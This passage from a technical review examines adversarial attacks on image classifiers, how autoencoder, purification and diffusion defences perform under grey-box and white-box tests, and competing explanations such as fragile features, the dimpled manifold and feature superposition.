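Yang and colleagues expect an attacker who does know to distort mainly G(x), because a classifier of reconstructions responds to nothing else.

The reason is clearest with principal component analysis, which keeps one part of a perturbation, δ_G, and erases the rest. If the classifier receives only the reconstruction, the erased part has no effect on its output, so the shortest perturbation that fools it has all of its energy in δ_G. If the attacker instead targets a classifier that receives whole images, δ_G could hold 4% of the energy with the same autoencoder.

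A VAE is not linear, so the shift may be less complete. Yang and colleagues do not report the lengths of δ_G and δ_R under white-box attack, which would show how complete it is. The accuracies strongly suggest that it matters whether the attacker knows the defence. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each defence classified correctly. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and the last column is the average accuracy over the white-box attacks not used to train the defence.

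| Defence | Clean | Grey-box PGD, ℓ∞ | White-box AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | White-box, unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| HGD | 80.8 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| APE-GAN | 90.9 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| CD-VAE, clean training | 86.8 | 77.1 | not reported | not reported |
| CD-VAE, adversarial training | 81.2 | not reported | 40.5 | 51.4 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 86.8 | see above | 49.0 | 27.2 |

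HGD fell from 75.9% to zero. The original CD-VAE might well do the same, but the white-box experiment includes only a version that had also trained on attacked images. When an attack causes an image to be misclassified, or nearly so, this version trains the classifier of reconstructions to predict the true class and D to predict the most likely wrong class from the residual. This encourages the autoencoder to move misleading class information into the residual. In the original experiment, the attack's location was observed without being a training objective.

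The modified CD-VAE reached 40.5% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 8.5 points below ordinary adversarial training. Its strength is that it resists a range of attacks. It averaged 51.4% against the four kinds it had not trained on, while PAT, a rival method that trains on perceptually small changes, averaged 50.3%. Yang and colleagues don't report a version trained on the same attacked images without an objective for the residual, so the benefit could come from the added VAE, the choice of training attacks or the split itself.

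Defences that don't use autoencoders can also be weaker against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences on 60 web-shop pages of the kind AI agents read. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%.

### Later defences that divide an image

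*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides a latent code into a factor s, which should determine the class, and a factor z, which should hold everything else. For a horse, s might describe the eyes and ears, and z the colour of the coat and the background. A diffusion model learns to generate the image from both factors, while a classifier reads only s. The loss also penalises information that s and z share, which the CD-VAE's loss does not. To classify a new image, the system purifies it, searches for the s and z that best explain the purified image, and then classifies s.

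CausalDiff is meant to push the perturbation into z, the part unrelated to the class. In both CausalDiff and the CD-VAE, the classifier reads one part and the attack is supposed to end up in the other, although the two designs seem to contradict each other. CausalDiff correctly classified 83.01% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 90.23% of clean images. Purification with an ordinary classifier reached 74.61%, and the split without purification reached 69.14%, so both steps contributed.

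Some other results suggest that the attacks were too weak. Without purification, accuracy was 91.21% both on clean images and under StAdv. When an attack has no effect, it has often failed to find a useful direction. In another of the paper's tests, which approximated the gradients, CausalDiff scored 88.48%, but the diffusion defence DiffPure also scored 81.40%, far above its scores in later tests.

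Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Adversarial Defense Framework*, reverse the CD-VAE's defence. Their system, GRFD, also trains a VAE and subtracts its output from the image, but they call the output "redundant features" and the residual "robust features", and train the final classifier on the residual. During training, a second network classifies the residual, and GRFD measures how much the gradient of that network's loss changes when the input changes slightly. This encourages the VAE to leave stable features in the residual, whereas the CD-VAE's objective rewards any feature that helps to identify the class.

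GRFD averaged 77.21% accuracy across five attacks on CIFAR-10, with 84.75% on clean images. Its average under attack is almost the same as the 77.05% from the CD-VAE's grey-box test, although one defence keeps the residual and the other discards it, so a good defence score is evidently not enough to tell where attacks fall. The attacks may also have been designed with little knowledge of the defences. APE-GAN averaged 72.34% in Li and colleagues' comparison but only 0.2% against the unseen white-box attacks in the CD-VAE paper.

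*Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Representation Learning via Filter-Based Adaptive Swapping* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Filter-VAE, which separates code entries that describe the image from entries that contain mostly noise. It keeps the entries whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard normal distribution exceeds a threshold. During training, the model receives pairs of images that differ in one known property, such as colour, and exchanges the entries that should match. If the exchange is correct, the decoder can still rebuild both images. The kept entries describe properties such as colour and orientation as well as class.

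Zong and colleagues tested their method on 8,000 computer-generated images of eight traffic signs, using 15 kinds of corruption, a sticker attack and PGD. It beat the comparison methods in 13 of the 17 tests. Under PGD with a limit of 8/255, it scored 80.69%, while the best comparison method scored 60.56%. It scored only 18.85% when the contrast changed and 44.78% when the brightness changed. These changes disturb shape and colour, which the method relies on. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for choosing entries has no theoretical basis yet, and they do not measure how much of an attack reaches the entries the method keeps.

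*AMRM-Pure*, which has no class split, hides patches of an image, uses a network to fill them in from the visible ones, and measures the error. In tests on 150 images from three datasets, even small attacks raised this error and changed which patches the network used. The defence adjusts the attacked image step by step to lower the error, then classifies the adjusted image. It depends on a reconstruction that reacts strongly to attacks, unlike the CD-VAE defence, which needs one that hardly reacts.

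### Diffusion purification under stronger tests

Diffusion purification has the longest record of repeated testing, and its measured robustness has fallen substantially. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that the method must add enough noise before denoising to remove the perturbation without destroying the object.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure and reported that it largely outperformed earlier defences. Its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 70.64% with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. This test used approximate gradients. Exact ones take a lot of computation because DiffPure runs the image through many random steps. A 2023 re-evaluation used full gradients and obtained 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) found a similar drop, to 45.83%.

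In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (May 2026) computed exact gradients through the whole process and averaged 50 random runs for each image. Under this attack, accuracy was 42.75% for one type of diffusion model and 35.29% for another. An earlier, weaker attack with the same averaging had left the second model's accuracy at 67.65%, making it look nearly twice as robust. Accuracy fell to 6.08% for a related defence that uses an energy-based model, which scores how plausible an image is.

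Much of what remains depends on randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws that the defence would use. Yuezhang and Wei cite the resulting accuracy as 16.8%, and they write measured robustness as a sum:

measured robustness = robustness with fixed draws + gain from unknown draws.

With the figures of 45.83% and 16.8%, the second term accounts for about 29 of the 46 percentage points. Whether it should count is still disputed. It offers some protection in practice, because a real attacker usually can't predict the draws. But it reflects how hard it is to find a good attack, while the first term reflects what purification does to the perturbation, which is mostly to compress it.

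Purification moves the image further from the clean original and also makes it look less similar. In Yuezhang and Wei's experiment, purification lowered structural similarity to the clean image from 0.965 to 0.796, where 1 means identical. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers rarely undo a perturbation and more often weaken it or change its direction.

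All of these figures assume an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel. *TARO* (2026) also reports an attack that instead makes smooth, low-frequency changes and keeps them perceptually small. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0% against it. Such changes resemble natural variation between images, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. This fits the smoothness explanation for the CD-VAE results, because an attacker can still use smooth patterns against a defence that removes fine ones.

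### Purification compared with adversarial training

Whether purification now beats adversarial training depends on the test. The best version of *AMRM-Pure* scored 75.83% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 63.35% for the strongest adversarially trained classifier in its comparison. But the paper notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. The same version scored 62.13% under 200 steps of PGD, averaged over random draws.

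AutoAttack is better suited to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, which has no random steps to obscure its gradients. The fairest comparison is therefore between 62.13% and 63.35%. This is roughly a tie, since the *AMRM-Pure* tests used 512 images at a time and sampling error alone is about four points either way. Other adversarially trained classifiers are stronger, and the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey scored 75.28%. By that standard, adversarial training is still ahead against ℓ∞ attacks, although the networks differ in size and training data.

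The strongest purifiers borrow from adversarial training, a competing defense. Fine-tuning the purifier with a classification loss raised *AMRM-Pure* from 50.57% to 62.13%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* goes further and trains the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, which raised DiffPure to 55.76% in the *AMRM-Pure* comparison.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) removes the randomness and looks for a nearby image with a low expected reconstruction error. It reports an average accuracy of 66.23% across ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. However, its white-box tests approximate the purifier's gradients, and Du and colleagues warn that such approximations have made energy-based defences look more secure than they are. Accuracy could be lower in a test that uses exact gradients.

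Purification is more promising against attacks that the defense was not trained on. In the CausalDiff comparison, an adversarially trained classifier scored 70.90% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit but only 2.93% under StAdv. One purifier scored 71.68% and 87.50% on the same two tests, though DiffPure scored only 12.89% under StAdv. But purification is slow. The *AMRM-Pure* variants took 12 to 33 seconds per batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, while an adversarially trained classifier needs only one pass through the network.

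## What the location of a perturbation says about why attacks succeed

Researchers disagree about why small perturbations fool classifiers. Five of the main explanations are compatible with a perturbation that falls mostly in the residual, so we can't choose between them just by measuring how much of the perturbation's energy falls in each part.

### An example with two coordinates

Consider pictures of cats and dogs that consist of only two numbers, a and b. An autoencoder reproduces a and loses b, so the reconstruction is (a, 0) and the residual is (0, b). A linear classifier computes the score w₁a + w₂b and answers "dog" if the score is positive. An ℓ2 attack moves the image along the weights, so the residual's share of the energy is

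w₂² / (w₁² + w₂²).

Suppose a is the brightness of the background, which has nothing to do with the animal, and b is the texture of the fur, +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats. Training then gives a a weight of w₁ = 0. To make the classifier label a dog as a cat, an attack has to lower b by slightly more than 0.1. This perturbation lies entirely in the residual and changes the true class signal.

Suppose instead that the animals differ in a. Dogs are much lighter or much darker than the background (a = 1 or −1, equally often), while cats match it (a = 0). One camera took all the dog pictures and adds 0.1 to b, and another took all the cat pictures and subtracts 0.1. A linear classifier can't use a, because its average is zero for both animals, so training again gives w₁ = 0. The classifier and the attack are the same as before, and the perturbation still lies wholly in the residual, even though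 b is now only a spurious cue.

In both cases, the energy share and the effect share are 100%, and a classifier trained on residuals alone would be perfect. To tell the cases apart, one would have to swap the cameras. A classifier that relied on fur would still be right after the swap, but one that had learned to recognise cameras would get every picture wrong.

An attack can fall mostly in the residual even if the residual contains no cue to the class. Suppose a is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and b is zero in every natural picture. Then w₂ has no effect on the output for any training image, so a bad value goes undetected in training, and the weights might be (1, 20). An attack of length 0.05 is enough to change the answer, whereas an attack on a alone would need a length of 1. The residual has 99.8% of the attack's energy.

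### Class features

According to Yang and colleagues, the classifier relies on class information in the residual, so an attack has to distort that information. The cross-training results fit this explanation on CIFAR-10 but not on restricted ImageNet, where the whole-image classifier recognises reconstructions far better than residuals.

If this explanation were right, the perturbation should also be concentrated on noses and ears, but it is spread over nearly the whole image. The explanation does fit the shift towards the reconstruction when the classifier is robust, if robust classifiers also use the broad shapes that G reproduces.

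### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain faint patterns that reliably predict the class but people don't notice. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the class, so classifiers learn these too, and an attack only has to reverse them.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made y · f(x + δ) as small as the size limit allows. The fur texture above is useful but not robust. Its scaled value, b/0.1, gives y · f(x) = 1, but an attack of length 0.15 lowers this to −0.5. The same attack would lower y · f(x)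 only to 0.85 for a feature with unscaled values of 1 and −1.

Their best-known evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always "cat" for dogs. (The random draw occasionally picks the true class.)
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
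4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, it looks like a dog with the label "cat".
5. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

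Their version of restricted ImageNet merges the classes into nine broad groups, which makes it easier than the 203-class version. The fixed rule is the harder test because a network that learned only what people can see would label every dog "cat" and score close to zero. The perturbations must therefore have taught the trained network something that also holds for clean images.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. They conclude that the vulnerability comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

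#### Objections to the relabelling experiment

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* argues that the perturbations are not essential, because a network can learn a great deal from another network's mistakes. In one test, a network trained on pictures of clothes labelled with a digit classifier's mistaken answers recognised 94.5% of handwritten digits. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their own result holds across different architectures, so the second network can't be copying the first one's weights and must be learning its features, as they had claimed.

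In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A new network trained on relabelled images with these perturbations learned nothing useful. Attacks can therefore succeed without using any predictive feature, although Nakkiran had to design these perturbations specially.

Ordinary attacks also seem to contain a large part that is specific to one network. In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network, then attacked the average of nine others with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They used the second attack as the shared direction and split the first into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part fooled the original network on 60.2% of images, almost as often as the whole perturbation (68.3%).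 On five other networks, it succeeded on only 20.3% of images, compared with 46.7% for the whole perturbation.

The reported lengths imply that the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the shared direction has about 92% of the energy. This probably overestimates how much is specific to one network, since a single direction can't capture everything the networks have in common. Even so, the residual's share of the energy may mostly reflect the quirks of one network rather than features of the data. Passing the two parts through an autoencoder separately would show whether they divide between the reconstruction and the residual in the same way.

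#### Whether fragile features sit in the residual

An autoencoder trained with squared error tends to lose whatever varies little between images, and fragile features do vary little. Take a linear feature measured along a direction of length 1, with averages of μ and −μ for the two classes and a standard deviation of s over all images. Its usefulness is ρ = μ/s. An ℓ2 attack of length ε can move it by ε, so it is fragile if μ is at most ε. Hence

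s ≤ ε/ρ.

Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbations have length ε = 1.4, so for ρ = 0.5, s is at most 2.8. This is a weak limit. The values in a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so the total variance is about 3,072 × 0.25², or 192. At most 24 perpendicular directions can then have a standard deviation above 2.8. An autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers can reproduce many more directions, including some fragile ones, such as a slight tint over the whole picture. Fragile features are therefore likely to be in the residual, but not all of them have to be.

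The relabelling experiment could test directly which part of the perturbation teaches a network about the classes. One network would train on x + δ_R and another on x + δ_G, both with the target classes as labels. On CIFAR-10, the first run would nearly repeat the original experiment, because δ_R is almost the same as δ. The second would show whether δ_G, the small change to the reconstruction, also teaches anything about the classes.

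The fragile-features account predicts the result for robust classifiers well. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. For independent coordinates, the best classifier's weight on a coordinate is its class average divided by its variance v. For small attacks, adversarial training replaces v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the size of the attacks. Suppose the reconstruction holds a coordinate with a class average of 1 and a variance of 1, and the residual holds one with a class average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. The ordinary weights are 1 and 40, so an attack has 99.9% of its energy in the residual. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85, and the residual's share drops to 51%. The numbers are only an illustration, but the shift is of the same kind as the one from 94% to 51% that Yang and colleagues measured.

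#### Real signals and artefacts

A feature that predicts the class in the test images may be an accident of how someone collected the dataset, as with the cameras in the example. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. It mentions that people may be unable to recognise high-frequency patterns spread across the whole image. A blurry autoencoder would leave those patterns in the residual. The relabelling experiment can't show whether such features are real or artefacts, because its training and test images come from the same collection.

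### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain attacks by the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. In their theory, training first moves the boundary very close to the image manifold, then forms shallow dimples in it that put each training image on the correct side.

The manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional room, with images of cats and guacamole scattered over it. According to the theory, the boundary between the two classes is a nearly horizontal surface that passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than a vertical wall between the two groups. The classifier labels everything above the surface a cat, including a vast number of images that look nothing like one. An attack on a cat only has to move the image a short way down, and since that direction has nothing to do with guacamole,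 the perturbation looks like noise.

The theory also explains why the distance is short. If the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, a shallow dimple is enough for the model to classify an image confidently. Gentle bends are easier to learn than sharp ones, so training favours steep vertical gradients, which let a small perturbation change the answer.

Small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane formed boundaries of this shape. In a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence, because the distance doesn't show the boundary's shape and was already small before training.

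#### Another reading of the relabelling experiment

Shamir and colleagues use the model to reinterpret the relabelling experiment without fragile features. Call the height of the manifold zero:

1. The first network's boundary is at height −ε under the cats and +ε over the guacamole.
2. The attack moves the cats down to −2ε and the guacamole up to +2ε.
3. The second network trains on the moved cats with the label "guacamole" and the moved guacamole with the label "cat".
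4. Its boundary has to pass above the moved cats and below the moved guacamole, at a distance of about ε. It is therefore at −ε and +ε, exactly where the first boundary was.

The second network thus classifies unaltered cats correctly although it has never seen one with the right label.

This argument depends on which side of the boundary becomes the cat side. A boundary at −3ε and +3ε, with cats below it, would fit the same training images but misclassify every clean image. However, that boundary would have to swing through 6ε instead of 2ε, so a preference for gentle bends favours the correct solution. The argument doesn't explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 95.3% to 43.7% if the two boundaries are almost the same.

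The two readings differ on whether a clean image's height is related to its class. If fragile features exist, clean images of cats and of guacamole differ slightly in height. In the simplest dimpled model, both are at height zero and only the boundary moves, as in the example where b is zero in every natural picture.

The residual is a rough proxy for height off the manifold, and a classifier trained on residuals predicts the class with more than 80% accuracy on both datasets. This counts against the simplest version of the model. But the CD-VAE's training encourages class information in the residual, and a blurry autoencoder also leaves plenty of on-manifold detail there. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, with off-manifold directions corresponding to fragile features and on-manifold directions to robust ones.

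#### Evidence for and against the model

According to the theory, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the decision boundary. This increases the distance to the boundary perpendicular to the manifold but hardly changes the distance along the manifold. The gradient therefore turns towards the manifold, so more of an attack on a robust classifier should appear in the reconstruction.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, provide some of the best evidence that the manifold plays a role in why attacks succeed. They trained a network on 66 million different generated images of curves to recognise whether a curve crosses itself, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. A program drew each curve from a list of numbers and could compute the correct label after any change to those numbers. Attacks on the pixels cut accuracy to 12.86%, but the most effective attack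 on the numbers behind the curve, which stays on the manifold, cut it only to 94.8%.

The errors that remained on the manifold were mostly hard cases, such as curves that barely touched. Training with random pixel noise, which thickens the manifold, had a similar effect. Since one program drew both classes, the off-manifold errors are unlikely to come from an accident of data collection. Kindermans and Staats caution that it is very hard to decide whether a natural photograph is on the manifold.

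Criticism of the dimpled model has mostly been indirect. Bordt and colleagues found that training turned a digit classifier's gradient towards the manifold, whereas the dimpled model predicts steep gradients away from it. In Shamir and colleagues' own projections, CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which attacks pointed away from the manifold more than noise did. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial examples exist on the manifold too, so moving off it can't be the whole explanation. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why perturbations transfer between networks.

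### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class:

{x : p(class | x) > 0.9}.

To sample it, they fill an image with uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of, say, "cat" until it exceeds 90%. They repeat this from many starting points and measure how widely the results spread. The participation ratio is

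(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λ's are the variances along the samples' principal components. If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k.

The ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, some part of it is probably close to any given picture of a dog.

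They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional sets, and the search had to travel further from the initial noise to reach them. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250. For a few of their classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, the samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

For any continuous classifier, an image accepted with more than 90% confidence can change slightly in every direction and still be accepted, so strictly speaking each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio measures spread, and uniform noise is already spread over all 3,072 dimensions. For ordinary networks, the search ends close to the noise it started from, so a ratio of 3,060 mainly shows that a tiny change to almost any noise image is enough to make such a network classify it as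 a cat.

The correlation with robustness is also uneven. One network with 43% accuracy under attack still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a classifier can become much more robust before its sets shrink much. Most robust networks became robust through adversarial training, which could cause both the smaller sets and the higher accuracy under attack.

#### What a low-dimensional reconstruction would keep

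If attacks can succeed in nearly every direction, a low-dimensional reconstruction will miss most of them. An attack direction chosen without regard to the autoencoder would, on average, have the same share of its energy in the reconstruction as random noise. For a CIFAR-10 code of 128 numbers, that share is about 4%, the same as the share of attack energy in the CD-VAE's reconstruction. On this account, class features aren't needed to explain the CIFAR-10 result.

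Dimension alone doesn't explain the result for robust classifiers. If attacks on them were confined to 250 directions instead of 3,060, and those directions were unrelated to natural images, the reconstruction would still contain only about 4% of the energy on average. To reach 40%, the directions would have to resemble the ones the autoencoder reproduces. Salvatore and colleagues checked something similar and found that the main directions of the robust networks' sets aligned with those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

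But they also found that samples from more robust networks have more of their energy at low frequencies, as natural images do. Smoothness may therefore explain the shift better than dimension does.

Salvatore and colleagues object to the fragile-features account because robust networks compress the entire set of images they accept, rather than only ignoring certain features. The two accounts may be closer than this objection suggests, because if a network stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns, noise would also need larger and more specific changes before the network classified it as a cat.

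### Interference between features

A network may also be vulnerable because of superposition, which means it stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the vulnerability of small networks more than tripled as superposition formed.

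Suppose a network has to store evidence for four classes in two dimensions, so it represents cars and birds as opposite directions along one axis, and trucks and frogs as opposite directions along the other. Its "car" score is then the evidence for a car minus the evidence for a bird, and its "truck" score is the evidence for a truck minus the evidence for a frog.

| | Car evidence | Truck evidence | Bird evidence | Car score | Truck score |
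|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Attacked image | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The evidence still favours a car, but the network classifies the image as a truck because the attack adds a little evidence for a bird, which ought to be irrelevant. Natural images rarely contain this combination, so the interference normally does little harm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that networks can learn to suppress interference while the total stays small, but an attacker can add up many small contributions to exceed that limit.

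Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a task of this kind. They derived the best attack from the network's weights. If W turns the input into the compressed code and w_j and w_k are the directions that represent classes j and k, the best ℓ2 perturbation for changing j into k is proportional to

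Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by this formula. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced a successful attack that left the true class unchanged.

The theory also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If features often occur together in the training data, different networks arrange them in similar ways, so an attack on one network works on the others. Transfer rose from 5% with uncorrelated inputs to 98% with strongly correlated ones.

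Results for image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues forced vision transformers to pass their output through a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the directions of the classes in that layer to predict how an attack would affect every class except the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two numbers and 0.16 when it had ten. The design accounts for some of the 0.89 correlation, because an attack that can change only two numbers has few ways to cross the boundary. Ten numbers give each of the ten classes its own dimension, and interference in that layer explains little about the attack. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

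Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit interference to be generally off-manifold, since natural data doesn't activate features in the combinations these attacks use. An autoencoder trained on natural images would probably leave such combinations in the residual. They did not measure whether the attacks are off-manifold, and they leave open how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features. Their method could be combined with the split by calculating the effects of δ_G and δ_R on each class separately. If interference is the cause, the effects of δ_R should match the method's prediction better than those of δ_G.

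### How the explanations fit the measurements

The table compares the five explanations with Yang and colleagues' results. In the column on robust classifiers, "favours" means only weak support, because smoother attacks and a blurry autoencoder could produce the same shift under any of the five.

| Explanation | Most of the perturbation is in the residual | Attacks on a robust classifier shift to the reconstruction | Cross-training accuracies |
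|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted class features | Does not distinguish | Favours | Favour it on CIFAR-10, count against it on ImageNet |
| Fragile predictive features | Does not distinguish | Favours | Favour it on CIFAR-10, unclear on ImageNet |
| Dimpled manifold | Does not distinguish | Favours | Count against its simplest version on CIFAR-10, favour it on ImageNet |
| High-dimensional class sets | Does not distinguish | Counts against dimension as the only cause | Do not distinguish |
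| Interference between features | Does not distinguish | Does not distinguish | Do not distinguish |

The dimpled manifold model fits the ImageNet results. Under this model, a classifier uses on-manifold content to identify the class but has steep gradients in other directions. Such a classifier would recognise reconstructions better than residuals and still be vulnerable mainly in the residual. This conclusion is tentative because a residual on its own is an unfamiliar input for the whole-image classifier.
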